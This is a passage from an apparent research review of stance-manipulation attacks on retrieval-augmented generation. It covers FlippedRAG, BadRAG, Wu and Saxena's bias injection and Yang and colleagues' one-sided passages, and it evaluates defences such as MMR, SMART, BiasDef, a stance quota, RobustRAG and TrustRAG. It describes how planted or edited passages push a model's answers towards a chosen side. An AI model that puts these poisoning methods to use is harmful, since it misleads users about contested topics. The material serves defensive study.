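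Combining separate answers limits any one passage's influence. In RobustRAG, the generator answers from each passage alone, and the system builds a final answer from the keywords that recur. This typically holds attacks on factual questions to a success rate of about 5% or less, but FlippedRAG still succeeded on 40% of questions when pushing for support and 47% when pushing for opposition. The FlippedRAG paper suggests that a false fact usually depends on one particular answer, while an opinion is spread over many words, each of which can recur often enough to be kept. The success rate alone understates the defence's benefit, because the defence reduced the size of the shift. The signed ASV was 0.27 for support and 0.30 for opposition, compared with 0.70 for both without the defence.

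### Who could alter the document

Wu and Saxena object that Topic-FlipRAG requires an attacker who has write access to the knowledge base and knows the subject well enough to choose a stance and guide the editing. They think this greatly reduces the number of possible attackers and the number of systems at risk.

The objection about access is strong for a private store. An outsider can't edit the shop's handbook, and someone who can might find it easier to change the refund rule than to run a two-stage optimisation. The objection is weaker when a system reads from the web. *FlippedRAG* lists Wikipedia, platforms that host users' posts and other public web pages as routes. Almost anyone can edit or publish such a page without access to the operator's database. An attacker could also leave the original page alone and publish an altered copy elsewhere.

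Once the altered text is online, the system still has to copy it. Wikipedia keeps a history of every edit, and other editors may reverse a suspicious one before the system next copies the page. A string that software chose for its effect on rankings may look odd to a person even if its perplexity is normal. A copy on an unknown website avoids those editors, but the operator's system has to collect pages from that site, and a near-duplicate check could match the copy with the original.

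The objection about subject knowledge seems weaker. The language model finds the missing points and writes the edits, and in the tests another model wrote the questions. The attacker mainly has to choose a topic and a side and predict what people will ask. That prediction may be harder than the experiments suggest, because Gong and colleagues measured the effect on the same questions they had optimised the documents for. They therefore didn't measure how far the answers would shift on questions the attacker hadn't foreseen.

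An operator's logs contain the questions that users ask, so the operator could keep a set of these for each contested topic and check the answers for a shift in stance after each update. In their later paper, Gong and colleagues acknowledge that attacks concentrated on one topic are easy to isolate or audit when that topic is under scrutiny. The operator would still have to decide in advance which topics to watch.

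## Adding accurate but one-sided passages

Topic-FlipRAG alters existing documents. If an attacker instead adds accurate passages that all favour one side, an editor will find no suspicious changes in the edit histories and perhaps no false claims to correct.

### Selecting true stories

In *BadRAG*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested an early form of this idea, which they called Selective-Fact as an Attack. They turned critical articles about a subject from established news outlets into passages and added ten of these to a document collection, making up 0.04% of its contents. They also tuned the passages so that the retriever would return them for questions mentioning the subject but for almost no others. The table shows the share of answers that were negative about the subject before and after the passages were added.

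| Subject | Llama-2 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0.5% → 67% | 0.2% → 72% | 0.03% → 53% |
| TikTok | 4% → 84% | 3% → 79% | 3% → 76% |
| Chinese people | 0.2% → 37% | 0% → 30% | 0% → 17% |

When the researchers instead wrote openly hostile passages about Trump, GPT-4 gave negative answers only 4% of the time. They suggest that the model's safety training helped it recognise offensive text but not one-sided selections of real reporting. They also suggest that answers about TikTok were the easiest to bias because it is relatively new, so the models had learned less about it.

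Besides true stories, this attack needed full access to the retriever's model and a string of meaningless text in each passage to raise its ranking. An editor might notice that text. Yang and colleagues add that the study did not separately measure how the attack changed the mix of stances among the retrieved passages.

In *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses*, Wu and Saxena (2025) presented an attack that needs neither the string nor the access. They renamed it Epistemic Bias Injection in a later revision of the paper. The attacker can only add passages, and doesn't know which embedding model the retriever uses or which documents the system already holds.

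### A score for stance

Wu and Saxena choose one-sided passages automatically and measure their effect using a polarization score, which places each passage on a line between two opposing views.

To find that line, a language model first writes eight articles that answer the question from different viewpoints. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the direction in which the articles' embeddings differ most:

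u = the direction of length 1 that maximises the variance of u · E(a₁), …, u · E(a₈)

PS(d) = u · E(d)

Here a₁ to a₈ are the eight articles, E gives a text's embedding, and d is any passage. The dot product u · E(d) is the passage's polarization score (PS), which measures its position along the line.

For example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers. An article in favour of compulsory refunds is at (0.8, 0.6), one against them is at (0.8, −0.6), and a neutral one is at (1, 0). The first number barely varies because all three articles are about refunds. The second varies a lot, so u is (0, 1) and the scores are 0.6, −0.6 and 0. The method needs no stance labels, but someone has to read a passage from each end of the line to find out which end is "for".

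Retrieval bias, like answer bias, is the change from before the attack to after it, in this case in the average score of the top-k passages. Suppose the retriever returns five passages about refunds that score −0.2, −0.1, 0, +0.1 and +0.2, for an average of 0. An attacker adds three passages that each score +0.3, and they displace the ones at −0.2, 0 and +0.1. The five passages now score −0.1, +0.2, +0.3, +0.3 and +0.3, for an average of +0.2. The generator still receives both sides because one mildly opposed passage remains, but the other four all lean the same way.

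Wu and Saxena compared the score with a language model's stance ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that both put the passages in the same order. This suggests that the direction of greatest variation usually reflects stance rather than another difference, such as tone or subtopic. However, the ratings come from a model and may be wrong for the same passages as the embedding-based score.

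The polarization score is also better suited to comparing whole arguments than small edits. Given Frias's audit, the refund edit would probably barely change the clause's score.

### What happened to the answers

The attacker in Wu and Saxena's experiments needs no knowledge of the subject. A language model writes eight articles, and the attacker selects the one with the highest or lowest polarization score. The model then writes ten more that take the same side but differ in evidence, framing and style. The attacker keeps those that score close to the selected one and publishes them where the system will collect them. A defender might therefore see several new pages on the same question that reach similar conclusions but share little wording.

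The main tests used 452 contested questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages relevant to them. Wu and Saxena added one, five or ten passages per question, supporting one side or the other, and the generator received the five top-ranked passages. The collection held about ten pages per question, so adding ten passages roughly doubled the material. Wu and Saxena asked for three answers each time, which reduces the effect of random variation.

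They also tried two other sets of questions. One came from HotpotQA, whose factual questions require combining several documents, and they had ChatGPT rewrite some of these to be more open-ended. In the other, the system had to continue conversations from Reddit. The table shows how often the added passages ranked above every ordinary passage and leaned clearly to the chosen side. The ranges cover the results for both sides.

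| Question set | Both | Only the lean | Only the ranking | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested questions | 86–88% | 10–12% | 2% | under 1% |
| HotpotQA | 72–76% | 4% | 20–24% | under 1% |
| Reddit conversations | 44–50% | 12–16% | 29–37% | 4–7% |

It was therefore easy to get the added passages ranked highly on the contested questions, even though the attacker never queried the retriever. Wu and Saxena had expected this partly because earlier research found that retrievers rank machine-written text higher than human-written text. Newer tests of that bias gave mixed results, so the close match between each passage and its question may matter more.

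The added passages quickly displaced the others. Without an attack, relevant ordinary passages filled about three of the top five places, a share of 0.64, which Wu and Saxena call "recall". Recall fell to about 0.54 with one added passage and to about 0.01 with the heaviest attack, when the retriever returned 98 added passages for every relevant ordinary one.

Without an attack, the answers' average polarization score was close to that of the retrieved passages, which suggests that the models added little slant of their own. When an attacker added one-sided passages, the answers moved towards the attacker's side on all three sets of questions, and moved further as the attacker added more passages.

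Answers from the three generators, Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and GPT-4.1, shifted by similar amounts when the models received the same passages. The DeepSeek model had also written the added passages, but answers from the other two shifted about as much, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on a model reading its own writing. All three models are old, so the results are only limited evidence about current models.

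The models' answers shifted even though the prompt told them to think critically. But the prompt also told them to form their own conclusion instead of listing the passages' claims. An assistant that summarises the arguments on each side might shift less, because it could still report the remaining opposing passage.

### Why fact-checking misses it

Wu and Saxena ran both the added and the ordinary passages through WikiCheck, an automatic fact-checker that compares each sentence with Wikipedia and labels it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The support rate below covers only the sentences that WikiCheck could check.

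| Passages | Could not be checked | Supported, of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71% | 63% |
| Added, one side | 69% | 73% |
| Added, other side | 68% | 79% |

A filter that rejected passages with many refuted claims would therefore remove more ordinary passages than added ones. Wu and Saxena attribute the added passages' higher support rate to language models' tendency to include facts that a checker can confirm.

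The results don't establish that the added passages were accurate. WikiCheck refuted 21% to 27% of their checkable claims and couldn't check more than two thirds of their sentences. It also refuted 37% of the checkable claims in the ordinary passages, which came from Wikipedia itself. Wu and Saxena acknowledge that the checker makes mistakes and that a sentence can look false out of context. The test therefore shows that this checker couldn't tell the two groups apart, but it is weak evidence of how many claims in either group were true.

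If a system retrieves five true accounts of refused refunds, even a perfect fact-checker would pass them all. Only a comparison with the wider range of evidence would reveal what they leave out, such as how many customers did get their money back.

Yang and colleagues point out that one-sided passages can be on topic and resemble ordinary ones, so filters that look for passages unlike the rest may also keep them. TrustRAG, one such filter, groups documents by meaning and looks for those outside the main groups. GRADA, another, links similar documents and raises the ranking of those with many close neighbours. It might even help the attacker, because several passages that make the same case could raise each other's ranking, while the only dissenting passage would have few neighbours.

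### Reranking for variety

If the problem is too many similar passages, an operator could choose a more varied set. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, introduced a method for this called maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It was meant to reduce repetition in search results and summaries, long before RAG. MMR picks passages one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest value of

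λ · sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) · (the highest similarity between d and any passage already chosen)

Here q is the question, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of relevance relative to variety. MMR gives the ordinary relevance ranking at λ = 1 and ranks only by variety at λ = 0. Carbonell and Goldstein suggest starting a search with λ at about 0.3 to survey a subject, then moving to about 0.7 to focus on the important parts.

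Suppose λ is 0.5 and MMR has already chosen one of the attacker's passages. A second passage from the attacker has a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first, so it scores 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05. An ordinary passage with a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.4 to the first scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so MMR chooses it instead. But if the attacker's second passage uses different evidence and wording, its similarity to the first might be only 0.5. It would then score 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, and MMR would choose it over the ordinary passage.

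Yang and colleagues note that passages on the same side can use different arguments, so limiting repetition doesn't limit how many passages support that side. Wu and Saxena's attacker varies the articles for this reason.

*SMART-RAG* (Li, Hu and Wan, 2024) introduces SMART, a method that considers relevance, variety and contradiction together. It scores a set of passages with a determinant, a number calculated from a table of their similarities. If two passages are equally relevant and contradictions are ignored, the score is proportional to 1 − s², where s is their similarity. This factor is 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.91 for a similarity of 0.3.

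SMART also uses a language model to estimate how likely each pair of passages is to contradict each other. It treats contradictory passages as more alike, which makes it less likely to choose both. In an example from Li and colleagues, one passage reports that a treatment halves symptoms and another reports that it doesn't work. Avoiding such conflicts helped a little on tests that ask whether a claim is true. On one of them, FEVER, it raised accuracy from 92.3% to 93.5%.

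On a contested question, the generator most needs the passages that contradict the attacker's. Once SMART has chosen a one-sided passage, its penalty for contradiction could make it less likely to choose a passage that answers it. The effect may be small, because two people can argue for opposite policies without contradicting each other on any fact.

Wu and Saxena also tested the retrieval half of the defence that Wang and colleagues designed for their BRRA attack. It adds random noise to the question's embedding several times, searches with each version and scores every passage it finds:

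score = ω₁ · f + ω₂ / r

Here f is the share of searches that found the passage, r is its average rank in those searches, and ω₁ and ω₂ are weights. Wang and colleagues expected an attacker's passage to rank well only for the original question. A passage that covers the question's subject thoroughly may also rank well for all the noisy versions, and the formula would then give it a high score.

The table compares the defences on the 452 contested questions. The recall figures come from the percentage losses that Wu and Saxena report, and the last column is calculated from their comparisons with their own defence. The ratio is the worst across attacks of different sizes.

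| Method | Recall under attack | Added passages per relevant ordinary one, at worst | Shift in answers, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.01–0.54 | 98 | 100% |
| Noisy searches | 0.01–0.50 | 20 | 95% |
| MMR | 0.22–0.34 | 0.85 | 68% |
| SMART | 0.22–0.37 | 0.86 | 60% |

Reranking with MMR or SMART kept the attacker's passages from filling nearly all of the five places, but the answers still shifted by more than half as much as they did without a defence. Both methods also discarded many useful passages. Their recall was lowest, at about 0.22, when the attacker added only one passage. One passage can take only one of the five places, so most of the loss of recall must come from the reranking itself.

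Li and colleagues' tests support this. With no attacker, replacing a plain relevance ranking with MMR lowered accuracy on ordinary factual questions from FEVER from 91% to 78%. They don't report the λ used in the main comparison. A value higher than Wu and Saxena's 0.5 would preserve more relevance but remove less repetition.

The noisy searches barely reduced the shift. Wu and Saxena explain that random noise hardly changes the direction of an embedding with hundreds of numbers, so the similarity between the original and noisy questions stays above 0.9. This explanation doesn't quite fit their stated settings, in which the noise has the same length as the embedding and would typically lower the similarity to about 0.71. The method might therefore perform differently at another noise level.

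### How BiasDef works

Wu and Saxena designed a filter called BiasDef that uses the polarization score directly. An attacker's passages have to rank highly and lean to one side, so BiasDef looks for a similarity level above which the mix of stances changes. It works in five steps:

1. The retriever collects 20 candidate passages, four times as many as the generator will receive.
2. BiasDef gives each candidate two numbers: its similarity to the question and its polarization score.
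3. It tries many cut-offs on the similarity scale. Each cut-off divides the candidates into a less similar group and a more similar group.
4. For each cut-off, it measures how much the two groups' polarization scores differ, and keeps the cut-off where they differ most.
5. It discards every candidate above that cut-off and passes on the five most similar of the rest.

The measure in the fourth step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

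KL = Σ L(y) · ln(L(y) / R(y)), summed over the possible polarization scores y

Here L(y) is the share of the less similar group with score y, and R(y) is the share of the more similar group with that score. The result is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution of scores and grows as the distributions diverge.

For example, suppose every passage is either for or against compulsory refunds, and the ordinary ones are evenly divided. At one cut-off, the less similar group is half for and half against, while the more similar group is 90% for. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. A lower cut-off moves some ordinary passages into the more similar group, which reduces its share in favour to 70% and the divergence to 0.09. BiasDef therefore uses the first cut-off and discards the group that is 90% for.

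In the main tests, BiasDef reduced the shift in the answers to about a sixth of its undefended size. The reduction differed between models and sets of questions:

| Generator or question set | Shift in answers reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, contested questions | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, contested questions | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, contested questions | 5.1 |
| HotpotQA | 4.9 |
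| Reddit conversations | 2.5 |

With BiasDef, recall under attack was between 0.48 and 0.60, well above the levels for MMR and SMART. Added passages took an average of 4% of the top five places when the attacker added one passage, and 19% to 20% when the attacker added five or ten. BiasDef removed every added passage for more than 70% of questions, so in the larger attacks, added passages must have taken a large share of the places on the remaining questions to bring the average to almost 20%. BiasDef therefore seems to work very well on most questions and poorly on some, a difference that the average alone doesn't show.

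The filter added an average of 465 milliseconds per question, which is short compared with the time a model takes to write an answer. But BiasDef also needs the eight articles that define the line between the two views. Wu and Saxena's published code uses a separate script to prepare these articles for a new set of questions, so the 465 milliseconds probably don't include the time needed to write them. A public assistant that receives unfamiliar questions would have to write the articles as each question arrives or go without the filter.

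BiasDef also discards useful passages when there is no attack, because its published steps look for the best cut-off without first testing whether an attack has taken place. On the unaltered collection, recall fell from 0.64 to 0.56. Recall was slightly higher with one added passage (0.58 to 0.60) than with none, perhaps because the cut-off then removed the added passage instead of an ordinary one.

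### When the best match is the right one

BiasDef discards the passages most similar to the question. When several good pages cover a contested topic, the next most similar passages may be almost as useful. But if a customer asks the shop's assistant about returning goods after three weeks, the closest match is probably the refund clause itself. BiasDef could remove it and leave the generator with passages about exchanges and repairs. An operator would therefore want to use the filter only on contested questions, and would need a reliable way to recognise them.

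Wu and Saxena prove that BiasDef makes no errors if every added passage is more similar to the question than every ordinary passage, the two groups differ in stance, and the mix of stances is known exactly. However, 10% to 12% of the added passages didn't meet the similarity condition for the contested questions, and 19% to 20% didn't meet it for the Reddit conversations.

Two further theorems relax these assumptions. The first covers the error from having a limited number of passages, n. This error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many passages, or roughly 113 instead of 20. The second shows that some errors are unavoidable when the two groups overlap in similarity, and that the limit on those errors rises with the overlap.

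BiasDef has a bigger problem if the added passages rank below the ordinary ones. The divergence can show that two groups differ, but BiasDef assumes that the group more similar to the query is the attacker's. Suppose the ten most similar candidates are balanced, ordinary pages and the next ten are one-sided additions. Without a defence, the generator would receive five ordinary passages. BiasDef would find the boundary between the groups, discard the ordinary pages and pass on five of the attacker's. A safer version might check which group is more one-sided before discarding either, although honest sources on some subjects mostly agree and could look one-sided too.

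Wu and Saxena argue that an attacker can't easily target such gaps without knowing which ordinary passages the system holds. This is reasonable for a private store but less convincing for the systems that concern them most, which read from the public web, because an attacker can search the same web. They also argue that BiasDef detects added passages more easily the more extreme they are, while milder ones shift the answers less. This trade-off would limit the damage of an attack, but several mild passages could still move an answer somewhat.

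The evaluation also favours BiasDef, because the same kind of score is used to select the attacker's passages, guide the filter and measure the slant of the answers. The correlation of 0.91 is somewhat reassuring, but human readers or an independent stance classifier would better test whether the filtered answers were more balanced.

Placing passages on a single line between two sides also leaves out how they frame the question. Wu and Saxena argue that changing how a passage argues for its position, without changing the position itself, is unlikely to shift people's beliefs systematically, but they offer no experiment to support this. Suppose the assistant retrieves two passages in favour of compulsory refunds, two against and one neutral, all discussing only the cost to small shops. The average polarization score could be 0, but the answer might never mention customers who can't afford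 to lose the price of a faulty kettle. A reader could then think the question is only about the cost to shops.

The effect of signs of authority in *One Shot Dominance* suggests that a passage's presentation can matter even when its conclusion stays the same. That result concerns models answering factual questions, not people's opinions, so it doesn't refute Wu and Saxena's claim. But it is a reason to test the claim before relying on a defence that measures only which side a passage takes.

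### Questions with a settled answer

The attack works best on questions where informed people disagree. There are many accurate arguments on both sides of "Should the law require shops to give refunds?", such as the cost of returns and the number of faulty goods, so an attacker can fill five passages with arguments for one side without inventing anything. But a passage that gives a wrong answer to "How long do customers have to return goods to this shop?" has to be false, out of date or about another shop.

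The results fit this explanation. On the narrower HotpotQA and Reddit questions, 20% to 37% of the added passages ranked first but didn't lean clearly to one side, compared with about 2% on the contested questions. One HotpotQA question originally asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Even when rewritten to ask how their backgrounds shaped their films, it offers less to argue about than a public policy dispute. Answers to both sets of narrower questions also shifted less than answers to the contested ones.

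The three sets differ in more than openness. The Reddit collection has far more ordinary passages per conversation, so the ten added passages equalled only about a fifth of that number. On a typical contested question, there were about as many added passages as ordinary ones. The attacker wrote the passages without seeing the collection, so openness probably explains much of the difference in how strongly they leaned. The smaller shift in the Reddit answers could also reflect the larger number of competing passages.

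Scientific agreement on a topic doesn't always protect it from this attack. Wu and Saxena say that it is hard to write accurate passages against well-established treatments, but they list vaccine safety among the contested questions. An attacker could collect true reports of rare side effects and leave out how rarely they occur. None of the reports would have to say that the vaccine is unsafe, but together they could lead a reader or a model to greatly overestimate its risks.

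An attacker who wants to change a plain fact would have to add false claims, as PoisonedRAG and AuthChain do. Fact-checkers could catch these claims, although the WikiCheck results suggest that automatic ones would miss many. An operator could therefore check facts strictly for an assistant that answers only from a staff handbook, and look at the balance of sources when an assistant also answers questions about policy, health or politics.

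## How much one-sided material it takes, and whether a fixed quota corrects it

In their largest attacks, Wu and Saxena roughly doubled the material on each contested question. Much smaller additions can also shift answers. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang and colleagues added two to seven short passages per topic to a collection of more than 50,000 documents and measured how far the answers shifted. They then tested a remedy that reserves a fixed number of places for each side.

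### The questions and the added passages

The 210 test questions cover 42 contested topics, with five on each. One is whether it is wise to sell birth control over the counter. The base collection is a 51,898-document subset of Natural Questions, a widely used research dataset. The system could also retrieve genuine ProCon arguments on each topic and neutral Wikipedia texts.

A language model wrote the added passages, each 45 to 82 words long, from ProCon material. Yang and colleagues built one collection with only supporting additions and another with only opposing ones. The generator, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main tests, received the top five passages and had to answer in three to five sentences using only those passages. The prompt also required it to answer without refusing or calling the documents insufficient. Answers might shift less if the assistant were allowed to say its sources are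 thin.

Two people independently read 252 of the 588 added passages, three for each topic and direction. They checked whether the ProCon sources supported every verifiable claim and whether each passage clearly took the intended side. All 252 passed after the team reviewed the passages that a reader had flagged and settled disagreements. This is much better evidence of accuracy than Wu and Saxena's automatic check, which couldn't assess more than two thirds of the sentences. But it wouldn't catch a claim that repeats an error in its source. The published figures include only the final verdicts, not how many passages the readers first doubted.

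### From share to shift

A separate model, GPT-5 mini, labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). The stance score is the average:

s = (1/n) · Σ v, summed over the n answers that count

Here v is an answer's label. Refusals, answers blocked by a content filter, and unreadable labels don't count, because counting them as 0 would make a system that refused every question look perfectly balanced. GPT-5 mini's labels matched 45 of 50 reference labels that one of the researchers had reviewed.

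Yang and colleagues describe the size of an attack by its poisoning share:

poisoning share = a / (N + a)

Here a is the number of passages added on a topic and N is the number of ProCon documents already there. For example, adding 7 passages to 30 gives 7/37, or 18.9%. The published shares are averages over the 42 topics. They leave out the rest of the collection, so they measure how much competition the additions face on their own topic. An attacker has to add little overall, since all 294 additions in the largest attack make up only about 0.6% of the whole collection.

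The table shows the stance scores without a defence, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Added per topic | Poisoning share | Supporting passages added | Opposing passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 (0.014 to 0.215) | −0.129 (−0.234 to −0.019) |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 (0.124 to 0.335) | −0.197 (−0.301 to −0.086) |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 (0.187 to 0.409) | −0.234 (−0.343 to −0.119) |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 (0.260 to 0.483) | −0.325 (−0.429 to −0.215) |

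A score of +0.373 means about 78 more supporting than opposing answers out of 210. It doesn't show how many answers were neutral. A system that gave 78 supporting and 132 neutral answers would get the same score as one that gave 143 supporting, 65 opposing and 2 neutral answers.

Scores moved further from 0 with each increase in the poisoning share, by roughly 0.02 per percentage point. The intervals for neighbouring levels overlap heavily, so the upward trend is much more certain than the exact rate. Random variation between answers should largely cancel out, because the score records which way each answer leans.

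Yang and colleagues measure bias as distance from 0, but the system already scored +0.043 on the unaltered collection. Relative to that baseline, the largest attacks shifted the score by about +0.33 and −0.37. The smallest supporting attack, with two passages per topic, shifted it by only about +0.07, and the interval for its score includes +0.043, so it may have had little effect. The evidence that two opposing passages per topic had an effect is stronger.

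The added passages reached the generator more often than their share suggests. At a poisoning share of 18.9%, they filled an average of 1.74 of the top five places (35%) in the supporting collection and 1.42 (28%) in the opposing one. The experiment doesn't show why they ranked so well. They were all short and to the point, while the human-written ProCon documents were up to 361 words long.

### Differences between generators

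Yang and colleagues repeated the largest attack with four other generators, using the same questions and retrieved passages. The table includes the main generator for comparison and gives the scores with the full remedy.

| Generator | Supporting passages added: before → after remedy | Opposing passages added: before → after remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 → +0.024 | −0.325 → +0.019 |
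| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 → +0.063 | −0.424 → −0.034 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 → +0.045 | −0.095 → +0.019 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 → +0.053 | −0.353 → −0.005 |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.495 → +0.058 | −0.314 → +0.043 |

Gemma shifted much less than the other generators when the added passages were opposing, and its interval, −0.188 to 0.000, reaches zero. If Gemma already tends to give supporting answers, a shift of ordinary size could have left its score near 0. Yang and colleagues report no scores on the unaltered collection for these four generators, so their tests can't show whether it has this tendency. The tendency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Gemma's two undefended scores are only 0.41 apart, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for the other generators, so it seems to follow the passages less closely. It also had the most missing answers, with 18 of 210 blocked or refused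 in the supporting collection.

### Two for, two against, one neutral

The remedy sits between the retriever and the generator and works in three steps:

1. A small classifier labels each of the 20 highest-ranked passages as for, against or neutral on the user's question.
2. A fixed rule picks the two highest-ranked passages for, the two highest-ranked against and the highest-ranked neutral one. If a side is short, the rule searches down to 50th place. If that fails too, it fills the gap with the next passages in the ranking, whatever their stance.
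3. The prompt gains an instruction. It warns the generator that the passages may be unbalanced and that length or forceful wording shouldn't decide the answer. It asks for the strongest evidence on each side to get equal weight, and for the answer to reflect any genuine disagreement.

Suppose four of the top five passages on compulsory refunds are in favour and one is against. The quota rule keeps the two highest-ranked passages in favour and the one against, then fills the other two places with an opposing passage and a neutral one from lower in the ranking. It can be applied without identifying which passages came from an attacker.

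The classifier started as a model trained to judge whether one statement supports or contradicts another. Yang and colleagues trained it further on 1,898 documents with known stances. They always tested it on topics it hadn't seen in training, and it labelled 90.5% of the added passages correctly.

To find out which steps matter, they tested the selection and the instruction separately.

| Added passages | No defence | Instruction only | Selection only | Both |
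|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, 14.4% share | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Supporting, 18.9% share | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing, 14.4% share | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Opposing, 18.9% share | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Selection accounted for most of the correction. On its own, the instruction brought the score 0.12 to 0.13 closer to 0 in the supporting collections but only 0.02 to 0.03 closer in the opposing ones. An instruction to present both sides can't supply arguments that the retriever left out. It was more useful after selection in the largest supporting attack, where it helped reduce the remaining score from +0.153 to +0.024.

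With both parts in place, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.8 included 0 at every poisoning share in both directions. The improvement was statistically clear at shares of 11.9% and above, but not at 6.4%, where there was less bias to remove. Yang and colleagues caution that an interval that includes 0 doesn't prove the answers are balanced.

Some bias remained with the other generators, which scored +0.045 to +0.063 in the supporting collection with the remedy. Three of the four intervals excluded 0. Yang and colleagues suggest that the generators' own leanings, the labelling model's scale or differences in style between the supporting and opposing passages could explain the remaining bias. If the generators already had this bias on the unaltered collection, the remedy may have removed all of the attack's effect.

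### Fewer added passages, more bias

Yang and colleagues compared the quota with two other ways of choosing five passages, at a poisoning share of 18.9% and without the instruction. One picked five at random from the top 20, and the other, MMR, penalised passages that resembled those already chosen.

| Method | Score, supporting / opposing | Added passages among the five, supporting / opposing |
|---|---|---|
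| Top five, no defence | +0.373 / −0.325 | 1.74 / 1.42 |
| Random five | +0.330 / −0.234 | 1.27 / 1.15 |
| MMR | +0.197 / −0.148 | 1.05 / 0.90 |
| Quota | +0.153 / +0.038 | 1.18 / 0.99 |

MMR selected fewer added passages than the quota did, yet its answers were more biased in the opposing collection, probably because genuine passages can be one-sided too. If MMR picks one added passage against refunds and three genuine ones that also oppose them, the generator receives four opposing passages, only one of them from the attacker. Counting only the added passages that a defence removes would miss this bias.

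The quota's advantage over MMR was clear only in the opposing collection. In the supporting collection, the difference of 0.043 could be due to chance. The quota may also have benefited from being able to choose from the top 50 results, while the other methods could choose only from the top 20.

Even with the quota, about one added passage per question reached the generator. Yang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the quota. The quota counts passages regardless of how strong their arguments are, so two strong passages on one side and two weak ones on the other would satisfy it.

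### Wrong labels and missing passages

In the largest attacks, at least one of the five chosen passages was mislabeled for 30% of questions in the supporting collection and 23% in the opposing one. Most errors confused "for" with "against", which is worse than missing a neutral passage because it gives one side a place meant for the other.

For one question about electronic voting machines, the quota increased the number of planted passages reaching the generator from three to four. Two of the planted passages supported the machines by attacking online voting, using words such as "condemns" and "disaster". The classifier labelled both as opposing the machines, so they took the two places reserved for opponents. The generator received four supporting passages, all of them planted, along with one neutral passage and none against. Operators should therefore test a stance classifier on passages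 that argue for one option by criticising another.

Wrong labels did limited damage on average. With the full remedy, the score in the supporting collection leaned towards the attacker by 0.032 on questions with a wrong label and by 0.021 on the rest. In the opposing collection, it leaned towards the attacker by 0.082 on questions with a wrong label and slightly the other way on the rest. These differences could be due to chance. The groups may also differ in other ways, since questions that confuse the classifier may be harder to answer evenly.

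The rule also fails when one kind of passage is missing from the search results. For the birth control question, the top 20 results included 11 passages for and nine against, and the classifier found no neutral passages even in the top 50. A third supporting passage filled the neutral place, and the answer remained supportive although all five passages were genuine. This happened in only 10 of 420 cases, all on two topics.

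The remedy adds little delay on a graphics processor. Labelling 20 passages took 89 milliseconds, about 1.5% of the 5.9 seconds Claude Opus 4.8 typically needed to write an answer. On an ordinary processor it took almost a second, or nearly four seconds when the search extended to the 50th-ranked passage.

The remedy also did little visible harm on the unaltered collection. GPT-5.4 rated answers with and without it almost the same for source support and accuracy. With the remedy, the rating for coverage of arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Two people who rated 50 of the answer pairs also preferred the coverage with the remedy. A method that always supplies both sides has a natural advantage on that measure.

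### Why defences against false text can miss accurate text

Yang and colleagues argue that TrustRAG and GRADA can miss accurate one-sided passages, because both look for unusual patterns of similarity that such passages may not show. They object to RobustRAG because generating a separate answer from each passage takes more computation. RobustRAG also has trouble with contested questions. They didn't run any of the three defences on their own collections, so the evidence for these weaknesses comes from how the defences work and from other researchers' tests.

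In the keyword version of RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, the final answer draws only on keywords that recur across the separate answers. Each keyword counts once per answer, so a single false passage can add only one to any count. For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove a minimum quality that holds whatever the attacker writes:

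M(r′, a) ≥ τ

Here r′ is any answer that the attacker could cause, a is a reference answer, M scores r′ against a, and τ is the guaranteed minimum score. In tests that mostly corrupted one passage in ten, RobustRAG cut attack success from over 90% to about 10%. But a question such as "Should the law require shops to give refunds?" has no reference answer, so there is no score to guarantee. The method also needs useful, honest passages to outnumber malicious ones. If six of ten answers mention the cost to small shops and two mention faulty goods, a threshold of three mentions removes faulty goods from the final answer.

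Gong and colleagues left RobustRAG out of their tests in *DiscourseFlip*, arguing that voting favours the majority view and so amplifies polarisation. In the FlippedRAG tests, RobustRAG more than halved the average shift, although the attack still moved many answers. Voting probably helps while the attacker's side is a minority of the retrieved passages and hurts once it is the majority. RobustRAG is also slow. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, it needed 11 model calls per question and took about 12 times as long as ordinary RAG.

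Those timings come from *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which uses the close similarity often found among an attacker's passages for one question. It sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and treats a group as suspicious if its embeddings are unusually close together. It also checks how many words the passages share, so that it doesn't discard a sound passage grouped with a single false one. The generator then writes out information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages and discards conflicting material. When all the retrieved passages were poisoned, TrustRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate with Llama-3.1-8B from 98% to 2% on one dataset.

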